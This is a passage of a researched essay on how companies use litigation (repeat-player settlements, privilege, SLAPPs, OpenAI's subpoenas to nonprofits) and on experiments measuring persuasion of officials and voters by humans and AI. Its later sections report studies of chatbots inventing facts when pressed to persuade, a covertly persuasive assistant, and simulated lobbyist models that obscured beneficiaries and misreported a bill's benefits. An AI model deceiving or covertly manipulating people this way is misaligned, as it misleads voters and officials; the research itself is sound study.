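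Galanter (1974), in *Why the “Haves” Come Out Ahead*, sorted parties by how often they go to court. A one-shotter, such as someone injured in a car crash, rarely goes to court and cares about the result of the case at hand. A repeat player, such as an insurer, fights many similar cases and also cares about the legal rule each one may establish. It can therefore settle cases likely to set a rule against its interests and fight those likely to set a favorable one.

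Suppose the courts have not yet decided whether a warning label protects a manufacturer from lawsuits. A ruling that it does would save the company $20 million on later claims, and the opposite ruling would cost it $20 million. Two customers sue for $1 million each. The first has a sympathetic story and an excellent lawyer, so the company has a 30% chance of winning. If it fights, it can expect to lose $8 million on later claims and $700,000 in damages, so it would pay up to $8.7 million to settle a claim worth $700,000 to the customer. The company has an 80% chance of winning the second case. It can expect to gain $12 million on later claims and lose only $200,000 in damages, so it should go to trial even if its lawyers cost several million.

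If the company faces equal numbers of both kinds of case and settles all of the first kind, it will win 80% of the cases that courts decide, compared with 55% if it fought them all. Its record in court is therefore a poor measure of how often it was in the right, and judges make the law from its opponents' weaker cases.

This selection also makes Galanter's theory hard to test. Lempert objected in *A Classic at 25* that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing matters in litigation, or even that richer parties come out ahead. Epp points out in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"* that parties with more resources are also more likely to be repeat players, so a study has to separate the effect of experience from that of money.

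Anthropic's 2025 settlement with a group of authors fits the theory. A federal judge had ruled that training AI models on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, which ended the case before an appeals court could review the favourable ruling on training. But the company also had a simpler reason to settle, which was that it risked damages of up to $72 billion. Copyright law allows up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully copies, and the settlement covered about 480,000 books.

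A repeat player can also gain by never settling, because this discourages other people from suing. Tobacco companies refused to settle for about forty years. In 1988 a jury awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who had died of lung cancer. An appeals court overturned the award, and the family gave up in 1992, after its lawyers had spent far more than $400,000 on the case. In a 1988 memo, J. Michael Jordan, a lawyer for R. J. Reynolds, wrote that the company had won such cases by making the other side spend all of its money.

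### Keeping evidence private

Attorney-client privilege lets clients keep their communications with their lawyers secret, so they can ask for legal advice frankly. It does not protect facts, so a company cannot hide a test result just by sending its lawyer a copy. But it may protect a report that scientists wrote to help lawyers give advice. This gave tobacco companies a reason to have lawyers choose and supervise research.

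Privilege does not protect communications that further a crime or fraud. Minnesota relied on this exception when it sued the tobacco companies in the 1990s, and the judge found that it applied to many of the papers the companies had withheld. In April 1998, after the US Supreme Court declined to intervene, the companies handed over about 39,000 documents. Claims of privilege had delayed their disclosure for decades.

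Sealed settlements and protective orders can keep evidence from the public even after a company has handed it to an opponent. A protective order limits what the parties may do with documents from discovery. Courts often have good reasons to grant one, such as protecting trade secrets or patients' privacy, and the parties often ask for one together because it speeds up the exchange of documents.

In 2015 Kentucky settled its case against Purdue Pharma, maker of the painkiller OxyContin, for $24 million. The court file, including testimony by Richard Sackler, a former president of the company, stayed sealed. The news site STAT asked the court to open the file, and a judge agreed in 2016, but Purdue appealed. The file became public only in August 2019, six months after ProPublica published a leaked copy of the testimony. Officials in other states could have used the file during those years,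 although some had their own lawsuits and subpoenas.

Secrecy also makes later lawsuits more expensive. Suppose it takes $2 million of legal work to obtain and understand a company's files, and each injured customer has a claim worth $500,000. If ten customers' lawyers can share the files and split the cost, each customer pays $200,000 and suing is worthwhile. If a court order forbids sharing, each would have to spend $2 million, so none will sue. The first customer can still benefit from a generous settlement in return for silence, at the expense of the others.

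AI companies now litigate over privilege too. Authors and newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement sought its messages with its lawyers about why it had deleted pirated books. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to disclose them. Judge Sidney Stein overturned the order in February 2026 because OpenAI had not given up its privilege (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Ducks Order to Disclose Confidential Counsel Messages*, 2026). Whitford's *OpenAI privilege order precludes difficult defense calculus for AI companies* (2026) calls the decision reassuring for companies that want to keep such messages private while reducing their risk of maximum damages. The public has no way to find out whether the messages contain anything damaging, and the decision does not suggest that they do.

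### Experts in court

When smokers sued, tobacco companies hired historians as expert witnesses. Robert Proctor described their testimony in a 2006 article, *Everyone knew but no one had proof*. The historians told juries that ordinary people had long known that cigarettes were dangerous, so smokers had only themselves to blame. They also testified that scientists had honest doubts well after 1950, so the companies had not lied when they denied there was proof.

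Both arguments can be partly true, since people may hear of a danger while scientists are still arguing about it. Gallup found in 1969 that 70% of Americans thought smoking caused lung cancer, which helps the companies, but a smoker can cite the 30% who did not. The companies had also paid for some of the doubt that their historians described, and a historian who relied on newspapers and polls could easily miss this. Proctor testifies for the smokers, so he is not a neutral judge of these witnesses.

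A company can also ask the judge to exclude the other side's experts. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. Judges may ask, for instance, whether anyone has tested the theory, how often the method gives a wrong answer and whether the work has passed peer review. The standard applies to both sides, but plaintiffs usually have to prove that a product caused their illness. If the judge excludes their only expert on that point, the case is over, while a company that loses its expert can still argue that the plaintiff hasn't proved causation.

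The Court applied this standard in 1997 to the case of Robert Joiner, an electrician who blamed his lung cancer on PCBs, chemicals that General Electric and others had made or used. His experts relied on experiments with infant mice and on four studies of workers, one of which found a rise in lung cancer deaths that was not statistically significant. The Court examined the studies separately, found each inadequate, and upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts.

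Taking studies one at a time can mislead a judge. Suppose five independent studies each find a similar increase in risk, and chance alone would produce a result as strong as any one of them 23% of the time. None is statistically significant by itself, but chance would produce the combined result less than 1% of the time. Joiner's studies may well have been too weak even in combination, since some involved other chemicals, but a company facing many small studies has reason to want the judge to consider them separately. *Daubert* is also a poor defence against biased production, because a judge who examines a sound published study cannot see the ones a company did not publish.

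Judges sometimes discount research because of who paid for it. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Exxon funded academic research on how unpredictably juries award punitive damages. When the Supreme Court reviewed the punitive damages against Exxon in 2008, it mentioned this research in a footnote but declined to rely on it because Exxon had paid for part of it. The Court still cut the damages from $2.5 billion to $507.5 million. Exxon had other arguments, so the research may have contributed nothing.

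### Suits against critics

A company or official brings a strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP, mainly to burden a critic with the cost and worry of defending against it. The plaintiff can achieve this even if it loses. Most US states now have laws that let a defendant ask for early dismissal, and many require the plaintiff to pay the defendant's legal fees if the request succeeds. In 2024 a federal judge used California's law to dismiss most of a suit by X, Elon Musk's social media company, against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published critical research on the platform. The judge wrote that the case was about punishing the group for its speech.

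North Dakota has no such law. Energy Transfer, which developed the Dakota Access oil pipeline there, sued Greenpeace over protests in 2016 and 2017. According to KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026), a jury found in early 2025 that Greenpeace had incited illegal acts against the company and published false statements that harmed its reputation. The jury awarded the company about $667 million. Judge James Gion later cut this to $345 million, and on November 2, 2026, he refused a new trial.

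Greenpeace will appeal to the state's supreme court. It argues that many people in the county where the trial took place had bad memories of the protests or depended on the energy industry, and that the jury instructions contained major errors. Greenpeace (2026) also calls the suit an attempt to rewrite the history of the Indigenous-led protests. Energy Transfer replies that a unanimous jury held Greenpeace responsible after a full trial. Gion noted that every juror had sworn to be impartial, and left Greenpeace's claims that he made legal errors for the appeal.

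A committee of lawyers and scholars watched all 18 days of the trial and called it fundamentally unfair, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *SLAPP lawsuit violated Greenpeace's rights to a fair trial, lawyers say* (2026). The committee calls itself independent, but one member, Steven Donziger, has spent much of his career fighting Chevron. He won a $9.5 billion judgment against the company in Ecuador, which a US court later found he had obtained by fraud. He denies the fraud, but his history with an oil company gives his view of this trial less weight than a neutral observer's would have.

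The verdict makes it hard to dismiss the suit as baseless, at least until the appeal. But a company with a valid claim may still sue partly to frighten its critics. Energy Transfer's chief executive, Kelcy Warren, told an interviewer in 2017 that money was not his main objective and that he wanted to show that such protests would not be tolerated. He may have wanted to deter illegal acts, which is a normal purpose of lawsuits, or protest in general. To tell which the suit deterred, researchers would have to find out whether other groups gave up lawful campaigns after the verdict. The suit cannot have saved the pipeline itself, because oil was already flowing when the company sued.

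Greenpeace International has sued Energy Transfer in the Netherlands, accusing it of abusing the American legal system. *Greenpeace's Dutch Anti-SLAPP Case Against Oil Pipeline Giant Advances* (Drugmand, 2026) reported progress in the case in June. But in August Gion ordered Greenpeace to withdraw any claim in the Dutch case that the North Dakota suit lacks a legal foundation. He also barred it from seeking compensation that would offset the jury's award.

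### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

A company already in court can demand documents from critics without suing them. Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its plan to become a for-profit company. In August 2025, as part of its defence, OpenAI began sending subpoenas (legally binding demands for evidence) to nonprofits that had criticised the plan. At least seven had received them by October, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025).

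One was the Midas Project, a watchdog group whose founder, Tyler Johnston, is its only employee. OpenAI wanted to know who had funded the group, and when and how much each donor had given. It also asked for the group's documents and communications about OpenAI's structure, some of which involved confidential conversations with former employees. Encode, which had three full-time staff, had worked on California's AI safety law, SB 53, and had to answer a request for its communications about the law. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received his subpoena while the bill was still under negotiation.

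OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with people who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon said it had not fully disclosed its funding. He also described subpoenas as a standard way to gather information, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer, as saying the main goal was to find out who had funded the groups and whether those funders owned stakes in competitors.

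The public also has an interest in who pays for advocacy, as it did when Open Philanthropy funded fellows in Congress. But the requests went well beyond OpenAI's stated purpose. Johnston said he would gladly have answered a simple question about Musk, and Encode's lobbying on SB 53 has little to do with who funded it. Lawyers often ask for more than they need, so this is only moderate evidence that the company meant to intimidate anyone. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas, writing that "this doesn't seem great".

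The law professor James Grimmelmann told Field that searching through records, or asking a court to cancel a subpoena, would be expensive for such small groups. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. Johnston later tried to buy insurance against legal costs, but every insurer he asked turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute as the reason.

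Encode refused to hand over any documents, saying that Musk did not fund it, and by October it had heard nothing more from OpenAI. Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that a magistrate judge in Musk's suit made OpenAI wait for evidence about his $97.4 billion offer to buy the company. That order did not concern the nonprofits. If OpenAI hoped to stop SB 53 by distracting the bill's supporters, it failed, because the bill became law in September.

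### Test cases and challenges to laws

Repeat players can also look for a case that will change the law. For years before the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, civil rights lawyers at the NAACP chose plaintiffs and built up favourable rulings in stages. In 1971 the corporate lawyer Lewis Powell wrote a memo urging the US Chamber of Commerce to learn from how civil rights groups, unions and others had succeeded in court. President Nixon nominated Powell to the Supreme Court two months later.

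A recent example is *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The plaintiffs ran small herring boats and objected to a rule that could make them pay about $700 a day for observers on board. They asked the Supreme Court to abandon a 1984 doctrine that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court abandoned it in June 2024, which makes it easier for any regulated company to challenge a rule.

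The fishermen's lawyers worked for free through a firm called Cause of Action, which did not disclose its donors. The New York Times reported before the decision that the lawyers also worked for Americans for Prosperity, a political group funded by the oil and chemicals billionaire Charles Koch. The fishermen's complaint was genuine, and they attracted more sympathy than a chemical company would have. Several justices had criticised the doctrine for years and could have used another case to end it, so the funders probably affected when and how it ended more than whether it ended.

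AI companies mostly challenge individual laws. In August 2025, after a suit in which X took part, a federal judge struck down a California law that required large platforms to block deceptive AI-generated election content. The judge found that it conflicted with the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts. That December, xAI, Musk's AI company, sued over another California law, which requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. The company argued that the law would force it to speak and to give away trade secrets. If that argument succeeds, it could protect AI developers' information advantage more firmly than privilege does, because it would stop the state from requiring disclosure.

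A company can benefit from lawsuits without filing them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The department has also taken OpenAI's side in its copyright litigation (Hurowitz 2026, *Trump Admin Tells Court*). OpenAI and Microsoft argue that models learn from books and articles without reproducing them, while publishers call the training unlicensed copying that yields competing products. In November 2026 Judge Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Much like comments on a proposed rule, such briefs let interested parties put facts and arguments before the decision-maker.

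### Economics courses for judges

Rich donors have also paid to teach judges. The law professor Henry Manne ran an intensive economics course for federal judges, funded by corporations and conservative foundations. It was usually held at a pleasant hotel, and its teachers included several leading economists. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) reports that almost half of federal judges attended between 1976 and 1999.

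Ash and colleagues found that after the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions and made more conservative decisions in economic cases. The judges also ruled against regulatory agencies more often, favoured laxer antitrust enforcement and imposed more and longer prison sentences. The study used all published opinions of the federal appeals courts and a million sentencing decisions by trial judges.

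Conservative judges might have been more eager to attend, so a difference between attendees and other judges could reflect views they already held rather than an effect of the course. Ash and colleagues therefore compared each judge's decisions before and after attending, and accounted for trends among judges in the same circuit and year. For example, suppose a judge ruled against agencies in 40% of cases before the course and 48% afterwards, while the rate among the judge's colleagues who did not attend rose from 41% to 44%. The estimated effect would be five percentage points (eight minus three).

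This comparison could still mislead if judges signed up just as they were becoming more conservative. That is less likely because the course was popular with judges of all backgrounds and often had more applicants than places, which it gave to whoever applied first. The Intercept (2018) also quotes an earlier draft in which the judges' votes against labour and environmental agencies rose suddenly after they attended. A gradual change of mind would more likely have shown up beforehand. However, judges chose when to apply, so places were not assigned at random.

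In a 2017 draft, Ash and colleagues estimated that judges who had taken the course gave sentences 10 months, or 20%, longer after a Supreme Court decision gave judges more discretion. This result is harder to explain as a service to the donors, because longer prison terms do little for most companies. It fits better with the judges having absorbed the idea that harsher punishment deters crime. The researchers also found that these judges' colleagues began to use more economic language, so the course may have influenced judges who never attended.

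This is some of the best evidence that paying to inform officials changes what they do, because it covers real decisions by powerful people over many years. It is weaker evidence of capture, because the donors supported a course in a respectable subject and the judges may have been right to reject some of the agency decisions. The study also cannot separate the effect of the economics from the effects of the other attendees, the hotel or the economists Manne invited.

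### What discovery has brought out

Lawsuits have also exposed more corporate secrets than any other process. Lawyers obtained most of the tobacco archives, and DuPont's blood data, through discovery. Discovery works better than an agency's request because opposing lawyers have months to pursue an answer, they can question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that hides documents.

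OpenAI has lost several of these disputes. In March 2026 a judge ordered it to hand over parts of the journal of its president, Greg Brockman, and 88 million records of its models' output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In Musk's case, another judge ordered Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who has since left, to produce what lawyers called the "Brockman memo". Outsiders knew only that the memo was "self-deleting", so Musk's lawyers had assumed that no copy survived until they questioned Sutskever under oath, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025). A regulator who could only request documents by name would probably never have got the memo.

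Discovery still depends on the honesty of the party that searches its own files. In July 2026 the New York Times and 16 other media organisations accused OpenAI of withholding evidence and asked the court to punish it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). As OpenAI's opponents, they have an interest in making this accusation. Discovery also requires a plaintiff with a legal claim and enough money to pursue it. Unlike newspapers and billionaires, most people harmed by a product don't have both.

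State attorneys general can demand documents before they sue anyone. In August 2026, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation under the state's law against deceptive trade practices (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Officials can use the same power against critics of an industry. Reason's *Court Blocks W. Va. AG's Subpoena to Environmentalist Nonprofits* (2026) reported in October that a court had blocked a subpoena from West Virginia's attorney general to environmental nonprofits.

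## Experiments on officials and voters, with human and AI messengers

Lobbyists, donors and litigants choose whom to approach, so it is hard to tell what their efforts changed. An experiment leaves that choice to chance. If researchers toss a coin to decide which offices hear from a donor, then hearing from the donor probably caused any large difference in how the offices respond. But researchers can rarely randomise anything that matters much to an official, and they mostly measure replies, meetings and survey answers, and seldom, if ever, a change in a law.

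### Meetings for donors

Campaign gifts may get the donor a meeting even if they buy few votes. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested this with CREDO, a liberal advocacy group. CREDO asked 191 congressional offices to meet with members who lived in the district and had donated to campaigns. It told randomly selected offices that these members were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents.

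In the main result, quoted by Election Law Blog, 2.4% of offices made the member of Congress or the chief of staff available when they expected ordinary constituents, compared with 12.5% when they expected donors. Only about a dozen of the 191 offices did so in total, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The offices may also have inferred more from the word "donor" than that the visitors had money, since donors tend to vote and follow politics.

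In their summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman stress that the visitors were not rich or known to the offices, and infer that big donors get meetings much more easily. That is likely, but they did not test it. They also did not test whether a meeting changed anything the office did.

Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, found no sign of favouritism towards donors when they sent public records requests to municipalities in five states. This is consistent with the congressional result, because the law requires a town to answer such a request, whereas members of Congress can meet whomever they like. Donors may get special treatment mainly where officials have a free choice.

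### What staff think voters want

Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) combined a survey with two experiments in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*. In the 2016 survey, about a hundred senior congressional staff estimated how many of their constituents supported policies such as a higher federal minimum wage. Their guesses were often wrong when compared with estimates of constituents' actual opinions. Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for information were less accurate.

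This link between business groups and errors is only an association. An office that already sympathises with business may both seek out such groups and misread its voters.

Staff in the experiments reacted to imaginary situations. In one, they judged a batch of letters about a bill, and the researchers varied whether the writers were ordinary constituents or employees of a large local company. Staff tended to see the employees' letters as more representative. If they treat real mail the same way, a company could change what an office believes about its voters by getting its workers to write.

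### Letters from students and from GPT-3

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether a language model could write such letters convincingly, as they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote letters from the left and the right on six issues, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote new letters based on them. The researchers sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators and counted the replies.

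Legislators answered AI-written letters about 2 percentage points less often than letters written by students. Reply rates were almost the same on gun control and health policy. On education, the AI-written letters had a slightly higher reply rate, though this could be chance. On policing, taxes and reproductive rights, their reply rate was about 4 points lower.

GPT-3's emails sometimes contained errors that revealed a machine had written them. In one, "Rebecca Johnson" described herself as a single father, and at least one legislator noticed. Current models would rarely make that mistake, so the experiment is now mostly of historical interest. Nobody seems to have published a replication with a newer model, but the gap would probably be smaller today.

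A reply is also a weak sign of influence, because an office can answer politely and ignore the request. Each legislator received only four or five of the emails, so the result does not show how an office would react to thousands, as in the CiviClick campaign in California.

Better writing does not guarantee a better result either. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* examines a petition website that gave its users an AI writing tool. Human raters scored 417 petitions from before and after the change. The average persuasiveness score rose from 2.46 to 3.12, but the petitions were no more successful. Perhaps readers had limited attention, and a well-written petition stood out less once most others were well written too.

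### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Most experiments on AI persuasion use members of the public, who are easier to recruit than officials. The largest is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Almost 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Before and after the conversation, they rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100. The researchers measured the effect as the difference in final ratings between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

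A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinion 41% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The experiments also tested whether the owners of the largest models would have a big advantage. On average, ten times as much computing power in training added only 1.6 percentage points to a model's effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive. Using it to choose replies raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. A campaign with modest means could therefore be nearly as persuasive as one using a frontier model of that time.

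Personal data made less difference than many people feared. Telling a model about the user's views, or training it on such information, added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point.

Telling models to give information and evidence produced an average opinion shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be persuasive. Telling them to appeal to the user's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. The most persuasive models made more checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion.

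But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a model pressed for more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). If he is right, a campaign that cares only about results has little reason to stop the model from inventing facts. This danger differs from selective sharing, where every finding is genuine.

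People's choice of candidate is harder to change than their views on policy. In an experiment described in Scientific American, Rand and others had more than 2,000 Americans talk to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model moved preferences by a couple of points on a 100-point scale. Rand considers this substantially more than a typical campaign advertisement achieves.

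### AI against debaters and canvassers

Skilled human persuaders would be a harder test for AI than a written message. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against such persuaders on ten British policy questions. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited persuaders through a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

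| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Training against the AI did not help the debaters much. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions, where they could practise with the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but their effect rose by one point, an increase that could be due to chance.

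Slowing the AI down helped the debaters much more. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can say in the time available, and less from skill with words.

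Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims the partner had made (a correlation of 0.05). Wagner's theory of information capture concerns readers who cannot get through all the material. These participants did read the messages, but the quantity of claims persuaded them whether or not the claims were true.

The researchers also tested whether the AI could get people to give away money. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than people who had an unrelated chat, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is easy, though, so these results may not predict larger gifts well.

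*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that chatbots also got people to sign real petitions in experiments with 14,779 British adults. But the fact-filled conversations that work best for changing opinions worked less well for prompting action, so a campaign cannot assume that a voter it has convinced will act.

The canvassers were at a disadvantage because they normally talk to people and here had to type. None of the human persuaders could paste in prepared text, which a real campaign worker would do. The experiment is good evidence that AI is better than humans at persuading strangers in live text conversations, but it does not show that an AI would beat an experienced lobbyist who has known a legislator for ten years.

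*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds, using 5,267 participants and three policy issues, and found them equally persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and 19,145 participants, and found the chatbots more persuasive than the videos. But in part of that research a chat could last more than eight minutes, so videos may still persuade more per minute of a voter's time.

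*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives cost estimates from the published version of the earlier comparison. Persuading one voter costs an estimated $48 to $75 with a chatbot and about $100 with traditional methods. But traditional methods currently scale better, because a campaign can show a video to millions of people who would not agree to discuss immigration with a chatbot.

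### Eight weeks of hints or one open conversation

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in three US states, who spent four weeks getting to know it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks.

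One group's assistant had instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
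|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The one-point change could easily be due to chance, although the more sensitive measure, in standard deviations, narrowly met the researchers' threshold for significance. By the first two measures, an open conversation with about one in ten users would shift average opinion as much as eight weeks of covertly persuading all users.

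The assistant seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group never saw a mention. Being in the covert group raised the chance of seeing the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people it reached, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

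The hints themselves were therefore weak. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that mentioned basic income totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. Users whose earlier chats had suggested many openings for the argument encountered it more than twice as often as those with few, but their views didn't change any more.

Part of the gap between the two methods comes from timing. Researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while a covert user might have seen the last hint weeks before being measured. Among users who had an opening in the final 24 hours, the covert effect was about 0.1 standard deviations. The researchers warn against reading this as cause and effect, because these users may have differed from the others. But the result suggests a fair comparison would show a gap smaller than ten to one.

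The covert group was slightly more likely to think the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, but they did not use it any less during the experiment. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content, so ordinary customers might be less suspicious.

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade people both secretly and effectively by changing a chatbot's instructions. That is reasonable for a single issue and such a cautious approach, but they did not train a model to be persuasive or test an assistant that chose its sources selectively. Even a one-point effect, if real, could decide a close election.

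### Does it matter if people know it is AI?

Some lawmakers want AI-made political messages to carry a label, partly in the hope that readers will discount them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested whether readers do. About 1,600 Americans read an argument about a policy. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, and others that a human policy expert had. The label made no significant difference to how far they changed their minds. AIhub describes another experiment in which AI arguments against conspiracy theories worked even when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

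People may still dislike being approached by a machine. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in the United States and Britain imagined a campaign contacting them about an issue on which they disagreed with it. They reacted worse if the campaign used an AI chatbot than if it used a human campaigner. These results are consistent if an AI label makes people less willing to start a conversation but doesn't weaken the arguments once they are listening. Even if labels don't weaken a message, officials can use them to recognize that a stack of letters took little effort to write.

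### AI on lobbyists' tasks

Much of a lobbyist's work is noticing that a bill affects a client and working out what to ask for, before anyone tries to persuade an official. *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) was the first study to test a language model on this kind of work. The model read a summary of a bill and a company's description of its business, and decided whether the bill was relevant to the company. It was right in 75.1% of 485 cases. Answering "no" every time would have been right in 70.9%, so the model got only about 20 more cases right than that. The previous version of the model had scored 52.2%.

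Nay also had the model write to the sponsors of relevant bills. Its first letter for a drug company supported a bill that would let the government negotiate drug prices. The model asked for changes that would help the company, such as taking research costs into account, only after Nay explained that companies generally want profits and fewer restrictions.

*LegalBench* (2023), a large set of tests of legal reasoning, includes the same task of matching bills to companies. Today's models would almost certainly do much better than Nay's. But a company's own lawyers are already good at spotting relevant bills, and Bertrand and colleagues found that lobbying clients pay more for connections than for this kind of knowledge.

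Later tests have models play lobbyists in simulated legislatures. *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents* (Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, 2024) found that models could learn to make an amendment's intended beneficiary harder for another model to identify. In *PoliticalSim* (2026), models play interest groups that brief legislators, also played by models, on how a bill would affect their districts. Groups that would gain from the bill reported its local benefits as equal to or above the true value, while groups that would lose reported them as equal to or below it. This happened with all four models tested, which were fairly small and available for anyone to download.

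The simulated groups behaved much as theories of lobbying predict, but the models' training data probably included a great deal about how lobbyists behave. The simulation is therefore better evidence of what a model does when prompted to act as an interest group than of how real legislators would respond. None of these tests involved sending a model's work to a real official and tracking what happened to the bill.

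### Time, rivals and senior officials

Few experiments follow people for long. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people from their contest between AI and human persuaders, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donation experiment had no measurable effect after four and a half months. A shift that mostly fades may still matter if it comes just before a vote, but it is less useful to an industry that wants to delay a law for ten years, as the tobacco companies did. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, or people might tire of them. The eight-week experiment does not settle this, because most of its users saw the argument only a few times, if at all.

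Participants in these experiments heard from one side before giving their opinion, whereas a voter or legislator in a real campaign usually hears from the other side too. Nobody has shown that the effects of opposing messages can simply be subtracted, for example that a 13-point shift from an AI and a 7-point shift back from a human opponent would leave a net shift of 6. The opponent might undo more than 7 points by pointing out the AI's errors. Two equally good AI systems might cancel each other out, or might leave the listener too confused to support any change, which would help the side that prefers existing policy.

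Researchers know least about senior officials. These officials have staff who can check claims, and they meet the same lobbyists year after year, so a lobbyist who misleads them risks losing access. An AI that persuades by making many claims would run the same risk. If one in ten of its 37 claims were false, each conversation would contain about four errors for a committee's staff to find. But an official who had found an AI reliable on small matters for a year might stop checking it. Researchers could test this by giving some legislative offices an AI adviser for a whole session and comparing the amendments they drafted with those of other offices. Offices that volunteered would know they were being watched, and might check the AI's claims more carefully than usual.

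## Which methods AI systems or their operators could use, and which need people

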